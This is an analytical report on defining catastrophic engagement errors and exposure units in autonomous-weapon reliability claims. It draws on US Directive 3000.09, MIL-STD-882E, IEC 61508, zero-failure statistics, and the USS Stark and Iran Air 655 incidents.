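# Defining Catastrophic Engagement Errors and Exposure Units in Reliability Claims for Autonomous Weapons

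## What a weapon reliability figure counts

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Whether such a weapon is reliable enough to use depends partly on its failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by an amount of exposure. Anyone who quotes a rate has to choose what counts as a failure and how to measure exposure. A failure might be an attack on one's own side, on a civilian, or on a neutral country's ship. Exposure might be measured in shots, flights, hours of operation or objects on a radar screen. Many of the best-documented errors involve weapons that people fired or supervised, and those cases help in deciding what to count even where a person made the mistake.

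Public arguments about the reliability of autonomous weapons often define neither the failures being counted nor the unit of exposure. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), dated 26 February, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to lift the company's limits on military use of its Claude models. He wrote that frontier AI systems (the most capable general models) are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The statement mentions a risk to American troops and to civilians, which hints at two kinds of failure, but it gives no failure rate or unit for expressing one. Speaking on the radio station WBUR (2026), Amodei attributed the problem to a "basic unpredictability" in AI models.

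The Pentagon's position was mostly about authority. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on the same day that the department wanted the model for all lawful purposes but did not want AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*. He added that no company would dictate the terms of operational decisions, as Salcedo (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, later came closer to the substance in a podcast covered by SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Michael said the military was working out levels of autonomy according to risk, and gave missile defence in space as a low-risk case. That example seems to rest on the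 surroundings, since there is little else in space to hit by mistake, whereas Amodei's claim is about the software. Both could be right, because a model too unreliable for a crowded city may be good enough for space. Neither man named an event or a unit that would let anyone check his claim.

The Pentagon later barred Anthropic from its contracts. A federal judge ruled against the "supply-chain risk" label in August 2026, according to press reports quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), and an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Defense News's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Little public evidence is available for calculating a rate. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted that the department was not publicly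 known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. In November, Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested whether models would mark targets in drone and satellite images, but it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy.

### The parts of a complete claim

A reliability claim that an outsider could check has five parts: the failure event, the exposure unit, the conditions of use, the software version and the confidence level. An invented example would be: "Over open sea in daylight, with no civil air traffic in range, version 4.2 of the software attacks friendly aircraft in fewer than 1 in 100 engagements, at 95% confidence." Without the condition about air traffic, the claim would also cover busy airspace, where perhaps nobody has tried the weapon.

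An engagement is one decision to use force against one object, whether or not the shot hits. US policy has the term "unintended engagement" for the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A catastrophic engagement error is an unintended engagement whose actual or possible consequences put it in the most serious class that a claim covers. Four kinds of event are candidates for that class:

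- fratricide, also called friendly fire, which is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces;
- harm to civilians;
- an attack on a neutral, meaning a state that is not a party to the conflict, or its ships, aircraft and people;
- an escalatory strike, which is an unintended attack that could start or widen a war, whatever damage it does itself.

Because possible consequences count, firing a missile that narrowly misses a friendly jet is still an error. The classes also overlap. A missile that brings down a neutral country's airliner kills civilians, hits a neutral and may widen the war, so adding up the separate counts would count one error three times.

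A rate's definition of the event can openly exclude some deaths. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) excludes losses from hostile action, including military action, so an airliner that an air defence battery shoots down by mistake does not affect the accident rate. The figures for 2025 also omit Air India Flight 171, because the international group that classifies accidents still listed the cause as unknown or undetermined. Boeing states both exclusions, but a reader who wanted the total risk of flying would have to add those losses back.

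The definition of an event can include the conditions of use. In *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular on the safety of aircraft systems, the definition of a "failure condition" includes the phase of flight, adverse operating or environmental conditions, and external events. For failures two grades below catastrophic, the FAA also lets a manufacturer cite the service history of similar equipment, but the manufacturer must identify the differences and explain why the history applies. A software update to a weapon raises the same difficulty. For example, the hours that version 4.1 spent on watch count towards version 4.2 only if somebody can show that the update did not change how the weapon selects targets.

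### One record in four units

Suppose an air defence weapon spends 1,000 hours on watch. Its radar forms 20,000 tracks, each a continuing record of one moving object built from many detections. The weapon makes 50 engagements, and in one of them it shoots at a friendly aircraft. During those hours, friendly aircraft fly 400 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) within its range.

| Exposure unit | Amount | Error rate |
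|---|---|---|
| Hours on watch | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Tracks | 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Engagements | 50 | 1 in 50 |
| Sorties by friendly aircraft | 400 | 1 in 400 |

All four rates describe the same weapon and the same mistake. A seller would presumably quote the rate per track, and a rate per raw detection would look even better.

Converting between units takes one multiplication. The error rate per hour is the error rate per engagement times the number of engagements per hour:

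1/50 × 50/1,000 = 1/1,000

The same step with 50 engagements per 20,000 tracks gives 1 in 20,000. These figures are exact for this record, but they apply to another deployment only if the number of engagements per hour or per track stays the same. If the weapon moves to a front where it engages once an hour instead of once every twenty hours, and it still errs in 1 of every 50 engagements, it errs once every 50 hours, which is twenty times the old hourly rate. If it moves under an airline route, where distant airliners that would never be candidate targets raise the number of radar tracks tenfold, the error rate per track falls to a tenth without making anyone safer.

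A change in the mix of traffic does more damage, because it can spoil all the figures at once. Say that friendly aircraft were in range during only 10 of the 50 engagements. The error must have come from those 10, so the record is really 1 in 10 with friendly aircraft about and 0 in 40 without. The overall rate is a weighted average:

(10/50 × 1/10) + (40/50 × 0) = 1/50

At the next post, friendly aircraft are in range during 40 engagements out of 50, so the expected error rate becomes 40/50 × 1/10, or 4 in 50. The weapon is now expected to make four times as many errors, yet hours, tracks and engagements may all be the same as before, so every conversion factor still looks right. Reporting separate rates for engagements with and without friendly aircraft in range would fix this, although the rate of 1 in 10 is very rough because it rests on a single event.

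### When a unit is a good one

An exposure unit suits a risk if doubling the exposure, in the same conditions, should double the failures. Boeing divides accidents by departures because, according to its *2004 Statistical Summary* (2005), accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with flight hours, aircraft in service or passenger miles.

The 2026 edition shows where that correlation comes from. Landing takes up about 1% of a 90-minute flight but accounted for 35% of fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025, while cruise takes up 57% of the time and accounted for 10%. In 2025, by Boeing's count, the world's commercial jets had 36 accidents in 33.1 million departures and 78.3 million flight hours, or 1.09 per million departures and 0.46 per million hours. Because a longer flight mostly adds cruise time, an airline that swapped short routes for long ones could lower its hourly rate without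 landing any more safely.

Counting hours on watch has the same weakness for a weapon that sits idle most of the time, because the danger is concentrated in the few minutes when it has targets. Counting engagements tracks the danger more closely, but it leaves out every time the weapon rightly held its fire. A weapon could also improve its rate per engagement by shooting at additional easy targets. For fratricide, there is a good case for counting friendly sorties within range, because each one is an opportunity for the error. The figure of 1 in 400 is also the one that would interest the pilots.

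### Failure on demand and failure per hour

Industrial safety engineers settled on two measures rather than one. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, grades a safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A safety function is something like a valve that shuts off the fuel when pressure climbs too high. If the function has to act no more than once a year, engineers use the average probability that it fails when the demand comes. If it has to act more often, or continuously, they use the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, gives that dividing line, and PR electronics sets out the two scales side by side:

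| Level | Failure on demand | Dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) also expresses the demand column as risk reduction, with a SIL 3 function cutting the risk by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

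The demand rate links the columns. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the relation as PFDavg = h/d, where PFDavg is the average probability of failure on demand, h the rate of the hazardous event and d the rate of demands. If pressure climbs too high once in 10 years, and the plant's owners will tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years, the valve can be allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000, which is SIL 3. The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000, and a year has 8,760 hours, so they roughly agree for a device that acts once a year, but they diverge quickly as demands become more frequent. A device that must act every hour and fails on 1 demand in 1,000 will fail about once in 1,000 hours, which is about 10,000 times the upper limit for SIL 3 on the hourly scale.

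A weapon can fail in both ways. If it does not fire at an incoming missile, it has failed on demand, and the natural denominator is the number of incoming missiles. Shooting at a friendly aircraft can be treated as a hazard that runs for as long as the weapon is switched on, which would favour dividing by hours. It can also be treated as a failure on demand, with each friendly aircraft that flies past counting as a demand on whatever part of the system holds fire, but this requires a count of those aircraft.

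In civil aviation, the FAA wants a catastrophic failure condition, which normally means two or more deaths and the loss of the airplane, to have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The average is the number of times engineers expect the failure over the life of all airplanes of the type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly. This works because airliners do much the same thing on every flight. The FAA makes an exception for failures that matter only in certain phases, such as landing. For these, the manufacturer must divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is. A landing failure with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight would come to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour if spread over ten hours, and would pass easily. Under the FAA's method it stays at 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, outside the factor of three that the agency normally accepts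 as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. A weapons buyer could ask for the same treatment of the minutes in which a weapon has something in its sights.

### How much a clean record can prove

When errors are rare, many records contain no failures, so their observed failure rate is zero however long they are. The useful figure is then the upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at a stated confidence level, here 95%.

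Let *p* be the chance of failure on one trial. The chance of getting through one trial without failure is 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking natural logarithms of the exact form gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, cite papers from 1981 and 1983 for the rule and describe it as very accurate for large *n*. For 20 trials it gives 15%, when the exact figure is 14%, and for 50 trials it gives 6%, when the exact figure is 5.8%.

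Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to keyhole surgery in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. None of the published series they selected reported a patient who died or lost a limb because the surgeon had injured a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations across the series.

If the invented weapon had made its 50 engagements without error, its true error rate could still have been as high as 1 in 17. With its one error the rule no longer applies, but the same reasoning, using the chance of one failure or none, gives an upper bound of 9.1%, or 1 in 11, compared with the 1 in 50 found by dividing errors by engagements. Supporting the claim of fewer than 1 error in 100 engagements takes 299 engagements without error, and supporting a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Counting tracks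 instead of engagements does not strengthen the evidence. A run of 20,000 tracks without error gives a bound of 3 in 20,000, which sounds far stronger than 3 in 50, but at 400 tracks to an engagement the two bounds are equivalent.

The same formula works for exposure in hours, with hours in place of *n*, and it shows that aviation's target is far too strict to verify by testing. The commercial jets in Boeing's count have logged 1,969 million flight hours since 1959. If a given failure had never happened in those hours, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, still above the target of 10⁻⁹. Manufacturers therefore argue from the design. The FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so the calculation usually multiplies the probabilities of several independent failures. Even then, the agency generally considers a calculation alone insufficient. The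 same argument probably would not work for a weapon that mistakes one aircraft for another, because a single wrong identification may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The rule also has conditions. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, lists them as independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. A hundred test shots at the same model of target drone, on one range in one week, are not independent in any useful sense, because anything that would confuse the weapon is present for every shot or for none. An update during the series may change the probability. A trial also provides no evidence about fratricide unless the weapon could have shot at a friendly aircraft. A relevant trial is one in which the weapon could have made the error in question under conditions like those of its intended use, and few occur in peacetime.

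## How US policy and safety standards define a failed engagement

The United States was the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty restricting them. The Department of Defense first issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and the latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). One of its aims is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, so it is the obvious place to look for an official account of what counts as an error.

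The directive bans no type of weapon. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. Unless an autonomous weapon belongs to one of a few exempt groups, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before the military fields it. The main exemption is for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive this review when the need is urgent. It is unclear how many reviews have taken place. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed one, and in 2023 an official would not comment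 on individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch.

An approval covers only the weapon as officials reviewed it. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. The policy is therefore specific about two of the five parts of a checkable claim, the conditions of use and the software version, but much vaguer about the other three.

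### Failure and unintended engagement

The directive defines "failure" very broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or any inability to perform as intended or designed. The possible causes include software errors, jamming, decoys, human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, and unanticipated situations. An unintended engagement is narrower because it requires a use of force. A launcher that cannot fire at an incoming missile has failed, but it has not used force. It is harder to think of an unintended engagement that involves no failure, because the listed causes cover almost any mistake.

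A weapon's failure rate can be much higher than its rate of unintended engagements. Suppose a weapon fails in 60 of 1,000 activations and attacks the wrong object in 2 of those 60. Its failure rate is 6%, and its rate of unintended engagements is 0.2%. Engineers who fix every jam might cut failures from 60 to 10 and report a sixfold improvement without changing the danger to friendly troops.

In 2023 the Department of Defense added a sentence to its directive explaining that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. This is sensible, because a weapon that never fires would otherwise have a perfect record. But the directive does not quantify "acceptable", and it contains no numerical failure rate or exposure unit. It makes the undersecretary for research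 and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but gives no threshold. Testing has to meet a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, which implies that a more dangerous weapon needs more evidence, but the directive does not specify how much more.

Human Rights Watch also objects to the phrase "sufficient confidence", which appears six times in the 2023 text and never in the 2012 text, where testing was supposed to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. The new phrase is weaker but more realistic, since no finite series of tests can rule out a rare error. The directive does not state a confidence level, such as 95%.

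Any error rate for a weapon already in use depends on monitoring that records both the errors and the exposure. The directive calls for data collection and monitoring after fielding, but practice may lag behind. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons. Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

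### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Both definitions of an unintended engagement begin with "the use of force" and cover persons or objects that somebody "did not intend to be the targets of U.S. military operations". They differ in the wording between those two phrases.

| Part of the definition | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Link between force and victim | "resulting in damage to persons or objects" | "against persons or objects" |
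| Whose intention counts | "human operators" | "commanders or operators" |
| Closing clause | Includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage" | The same |

Both versions end with a clause about damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. The revision makes two important changes before that clause. It removes the reference to damage and adds commanders. It also drops the word "human", but this does not change the meaning because the directive defines an operator as a person.

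Human Rights Watch argues that the first change narrows the term. It reads the policy as still meant to avoid a weapon that targeted a civilian, but not one that harmed people by damaging civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official replied at a briefing that the aim was to broaden the definition, so that anything targeted by mistake would count as unintended. At another briefing, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, called the revisions as a whole "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense.

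The closing clause, which Human Rights Watch omits when quoting the two definitions, weakens the objection because serious damage to a water plant could still count as unacceptable collateral damage. However, the clause fits the new wording badly. Collateral damage is a kind of damage, so it belonged in a definition about force "resulting in damage", but it is not a kind of force "against" anyone. A lawyer could therefore argue for a narrow reading more easily than before.

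There are still good reasons for the change. Under the old wording, whether an attack on a friendly aircraft counted depended on whether the missile hit, which may be luck. The new wording counts the decision to attack, which is what needs testing in an autonomous weapon. It also includes near misses, and because errors are rare, leaving out the harmless ones would discard much of the evidence. The old opening was also too broad if taken literally, because lawful attacks often damage people and objects that nobody meant to target. It would have made every such attack an unintended engagement, leaving the closing clause about *unacceptable* damage redundant.

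### Three invented events

Three hypothetical events involving an autonomous weapon show where the definitions differ. In the first, the weapon fires at a friendly jet and misses. The 2012 definition excludes this event because nothing is damaged, but the 2023 definition includes it. A real near miss of this kind happened over the Red Sea in 2024, when the second missile fired by the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg missed a US jet.

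In the second event, the weapon destroys the right vehicle but kills eleven civilians when the commander expected two deaths. Read literally, the 2012 wording covers the attack because it harmed people whom no operator meant to target. Under the 2023 wording, the answer depends on the closing clause. If the commander had set two deaths as a limit, eleven plainly exceeds the commander's intent. If two was only an estimate, the answer is less clear, because under the law of war the test is the harm that planners expected, not the harm that followed. If exactly two people had died, the 2023 definition would probably not cover the event, so a count based on it omits deaths that planners expected and accepted, as they did in some strikes on Islamic State.

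The third case is a lawful attack based on wrong intelligence. An analyst reports that a building is an ammunition store, the commander approves it as a target, and the weapon hits it precisely, but the building is a bakery with six people inside. Because the commander intended to hit that building, neither definition clearly covers the building itself. The literal 2012 wording covers the six people, but the 2023 wording can cover them only through its closing clause.

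| Event | 2012 wording | 2023 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Shot that misses a friendly jet | No | Yes |
| Correct target, eleven deaths where the commander expected two | Yes, if read literally | Only if the deaths are "unacceptable" collateral damage |
| Lawful attack on a bakery reported as an ammunition store | For the people inside, if read literally | Only if their deaths are "unacceptable" collateral damage |

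Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon official both have a point, because the new wording covers more attacks that do no damage but fewer cases of damage to people whom nobody attacked.

Neither version settles what "intend" means in the bakery case. It could mean that the commander intended to hit that building, or that the commander intended to hit an ammunition store, which the bakery was not. On the second reading, both definitions cover the attack, and the weapon's record includes an analyst's error. Anyone publishing a rate needs to choose between the two readings. A manufacturer would want to leave such attacks out, which is fair for a claim about the weapon's software but not for a claim about the danger to civilians.

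### The 2026 review

These definitions may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the annual review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although the Pentagon already had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

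A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a weaker process would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire against US personnel by autonomous or AI-enabled systems (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He also warned that an incident could lead an ally to restrict American bases or flights, a consequence that death counts leave out, and that an enemy might provoke an incident for that reason. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

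The deadline fell on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the outcome of the review is unknown. Annual revision would make sense for fast-moving technology, but it would make error counts harder to compare across years. If the definition of an unintended engagement changes again, as it did in 2023, the count may rise or fall because of the wording alone. Anyone who publishes an error rate should state which year's definition it is based on.

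### Severity and probability in MIL-STD-882E

For system safety the directive refers to MIL-STD-882E, a military standard from 2012 that programmes use to grade hazards. Engineers grade a hazard by the worst harm it could credibly cause and by how likely that harm is. The standard has four categories of severity:

| Severity | Death, injury or illness | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
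| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost work day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost work day | Under $100,000 |

Any one of the harms can put a hazard in a category, as can environmental damage. A weapon that shot down a friendly drone worth $30 million would therefore cause a catastrophic loss even if no one was hurt. Because the categories are based on what a hazard *could* cause, a near miss on a crewed jet also indicates a catastrophic hazard.

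The scale works less well for the other kinds of error. It has no step above a single death, so shooting down a full airliner gets the same grade as killing one soldier. It also doesn't cover political consequences. A missile that crossed a border and landed in an empty field might rank as negligible by injury and marginal by cost, even if it brought two countries close to war. A claim about escalatory strikes therefore needs its own severity class.

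The standard describes probability mainly over the life of one item, and an appendix gives example values:

| Level | Over the life of one item | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to occur often | 10⁻¹ or more |
| Probable | Will occur several times | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| Remote | Unlikely, but possible | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ |
| Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it may not occur | Under 10⁻⁶ |

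A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. The appendix allows several denominators, including flight hours, missile firings, miles driven and the life of an item, and the choice can change the grade. Under the example values, the invented air defence weapon's error rate is "probable" when measured per engagement (1 in 50), "occasional" per friendly sortie (1 in 400) or per hour (1 in 1,000), and "remote" per track (1 in 20,000).

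The grade affects who may accept the risk. The standard's risk matrix rates a catastrophic hazard as "high" risk if its probability level is probable or occasional, but only "serious" if it is remote. Under Pentagon acquisition rules, a high risk needs acceptance from a service's acquisition executive, while a lower-ranking programme executive officer can accept a serious one. A programme could therefore move the decision to the lower-ranking officer by quoting errors per track, without changing the weapon.

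Counting errors over the life of one item avoids this problem. If the weapon will spend 10,000 hours on watch, ten times the length of the original record, it should make about ten errors. Calculating from engagements, sorties or tracks gives the same number, provided that each increases in proportion to the hours. Ten errors in an item's lifetime is "frequent" by any ordinary reading of the word.

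Software is assessed separately because, according to the standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is difficult at best to estimate and cannot be determined from historical data. Engineers instead use the severity of the possible harm and the degree of control the software has over the hardware to determine how thoroughly they must analyse and test it. Software that can cause a catastrophe with no chance for anyone to intervene requires the most rigorous analysis and testing, including analysis of the code itself. This process determines how much care to take but does not produce a failure rate, so a manufacturer could follow the standard fully and still have no figure to publish for how often its weapon selects the wrong target.

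### Which failures count against the system

Reliability figures come from a different process. Before a test, a US programme agrees on its failure definition and scoring criteria, a document that lists the functions the system must perform and the rules for classifying problems. In Army practice, a scoring conference, which usually includes the programme office, representatives of the future users and independent evaluators, then reviews each incident. They decide whether it counted as part of the test, how serious it was, and whether to attribute it to the hardware, the software, the crew, the maintainers or something else.

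These decisions can change the result substantially. In a hypothetical 600-hour test with 24 incidents, the board blames 4 on the test equipment and classes 8 as minor, leaving 12 in which the system lost an essential function. It attributes 4 of those 12 to the crew, 2 to maintainers and 6 to hardware and software. Counting all 12 gives a mean time between failures of 50 hours (600/12), while counting only the 6 hardware and software failures gives 100 hours (600/6). Both figures are legitimate. The 100-hour figure is useful for judging the manufacturer, but a commander who will depend on the weapon, its crew and its maintainers needs the 50-hour figure.

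The directive lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure, which supports the commander's side. If a confusing display leads an operator to allow a bad shot, attributing the incident to the crew removes from the record the kind of event the policy is meant to cover. The cause may be hard to determine when the software is a neural network. The 2023 text added a requirement that the relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technologies, and Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, connects this requirement with the opacity of deep learning.

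The list of functions raises a more serious problem, because a weapon that detects a friendly jet, tracks it, fires and hits has arguably performed every function on an ordinary list. Unless the criteria include holding fire against friendly aircraft as an essential function, that hit may not lower the reliability figure, even though it is the worst event in the test. Evaluators might record it under safety or effectiveness instead, and a reader who saw only the reliability figure would miss it.

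The exposure comes from the mission profile, a description of what the system does from the start of a mission to its end: how long it runs, how far it moves, how often it fires and in what surroundings. The required mean time between failures depends heavily on it. If failures come at a constant rate, with a mean of *M* hours between them, the chance of getting through a mission of *t* hours without one is e^(−*t*/*M*). Suppose the users want a 90% chance of completing a 72-hour mission:

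e^(−72/*M*) = 0.9, so *M* = 72/0.105 = about 683 hours

If the profile describes a 24-hour mission, the same 90% reliability requires a mean time between failures of only about 228 hours. A weapon with a mean of 300 hours would meet that requirement but fall far short of the one for the longer profile. For fratricide, the profile would also have to specify how many friendly aircraft pass within range.

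One reliability measure for the F-35 fighter was the mean number of flight hours between "design-controllable" failures, meaning those caused by the contractor's design. The programme had been counting broken nut plates (small fittings bonded to the aircraft's structure that hold the bolts of removable panels), which were among the aircraft's most common failures. It then reclassified them as "induced" failures, which removed them from the measure. In its annual report for fiscal 2014, the Pentagon's operational test office gave this as one possible reason the measure was improving faster than others.

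The reclassification was debatable. Nut plates broke more often because maintainers kept removing panels to repair other things, so one could blame the maintainers, the fittings or the parts that needed so much repair. The test office acknowledged that the line between inherent and induced failures can be subjective. Moving a fifth of the failures in a measure to another category raises the mean time between failures by 25%, because the same flight hours are divided by 80% as many failures, but it doesn't reduce the time the aircraft spends in the hangar.

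## A neutral warship and a civilian airliner hit in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988

Iran and Iraq were at war for most of the 1980s, and from 1984 both attacked shipping in the Persian Gulf. The United States was not a party to the war, but its navy patrolled the Gulf and began escorting Kuwaiti oil tankers in 1987. Two mistaken attacks there, less than fourteen months apart, killed 327 people. People decided to fire in both cases, so the attacks can only show how the number of errors depends on which victims a claim covers and whose mistakes it includes.

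On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 of its crew. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation report, which the US Navy (2018) later released, placed the ship in international waters, well outside the war zones that Iran and Iraq had declared. The Iraqi pilot believed the target was inside the Iranian zone, where Iraq treated any ship as hostile. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that American tracking data showed the Stark 10 to 15 nautical miles outside that zone.

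On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off and climbed towards the ship. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles. All 290 people on board died.

### Civilian and neutral victims

Civilian status depends on a person's relation to the armed forces, while neutrality depends on a state's relation to a particular war and extends to its ships, aircraft and people. The Stark was neutral in the war between Iran and Iraq, but the dead were sailors on a warship, so they were not civilians. Flight 655 was a civilian aircraft but not a neutral one, because it belonged to the airline of Iran, which was at war with Iraq and whose gunboats were also fighting the Vincennes.

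| Victim | Civilian | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| USS Stark | No | Yes |
| Iran Air 655 | Yes | No |

A claim would leave out the Stark if it covered only harm to civilians, and the airliner if it covered only neutrals. Neutral status can also differ between an aircraft and the people in it. Those on Flight 655 came from six countries, so some were probably citizens of neutral states. A count of neutral people might therefore include the event even though a count of neutral aircraft would omit it.

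As with the bakery reported as an ammunition store, both attacks clearly count as unintended engagements only if "intend" refers to the kind of target and not just the object in the sights. On that reading, the Iraqi pilot intended to hit a ship in the war zone, and the captain of the Vincennes intended to hit a fighter. But if the aircraft had been an F-14 on a routine patrol, the attack would not have counted as unintended, because the captain would have hit what he meant to hit, even though the attack could have widened the war.

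### The decision to fire on Flight 655

In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the decision to fire from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the impact.

Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. Iranian fighters had flown from there during a battle with American ships in April, and Iran had moved at least one F-14 there in late June. The Vincennes detected the airliner at a range of 47 nautical miles. The crew labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as the American command in the Gulf required for every track that began in Iran. The crew followed the rule correctly, but under it an airliner was presumed an enemy until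 somebody proved otherwise. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, later ordered a correction to the rule.

The identification as an F-14 came from IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that prompts an aircraft to transmit an identifying code. Flight 655 sent a civilian code throughout, but an operator on the Vincennes saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and announced an F-14. The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The operator had set the equipment to listen at the airfield's distance and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, and the weather that morning carried radio signals unusually far. The ship's main computer never attached the military code to the airliner.

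The crew could have caught the error by checking the airline timetable. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a sailor looked for the flight there but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the airports used different time zones and the flight was late. An officer also called out that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the aircraft remained labeled as an F-14.

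The ship then broadcast seven warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the civilian one, by Cox's count, and none on the frequencies that air traffic controllers use. The military warnings were probably useless, since the command had briefed ships that airliners would not answer on that frequency. The civilian warnings addressed an unidentified aircraft by its course and speed, so a pilot could easily think they were meant for someone else. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency at all, because he was busy with the climb and with controllers. The lack of a reply was therefore weak evidence of hostility, but the crew counted it against the aircraft.

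Rogers told his superior that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, and his superior agreed but told him to warn it first. At 20 miles Rogers held his fire. At about 15 miles, a crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending, as it might in an attack, but the recorded data showed it climbing steadily past 11,000 feet. Fogarty suggested that stress had led the crew member to fit the data to an expected attack, or that he had read out the range as if it were the altitude. Cox's explanation is that the computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and reassigned the old number to a US Navy jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got an accurate report about the Navy jet instead of the airliner. Fogarty had ruled out two aircraft sharing the airliner's new number, but somebody could still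 have asked about the old one.

Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time Rogers was also directing the gun battle, in which one of the ship's two main guns had jammed. Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision as the aircraft came within ten miles.
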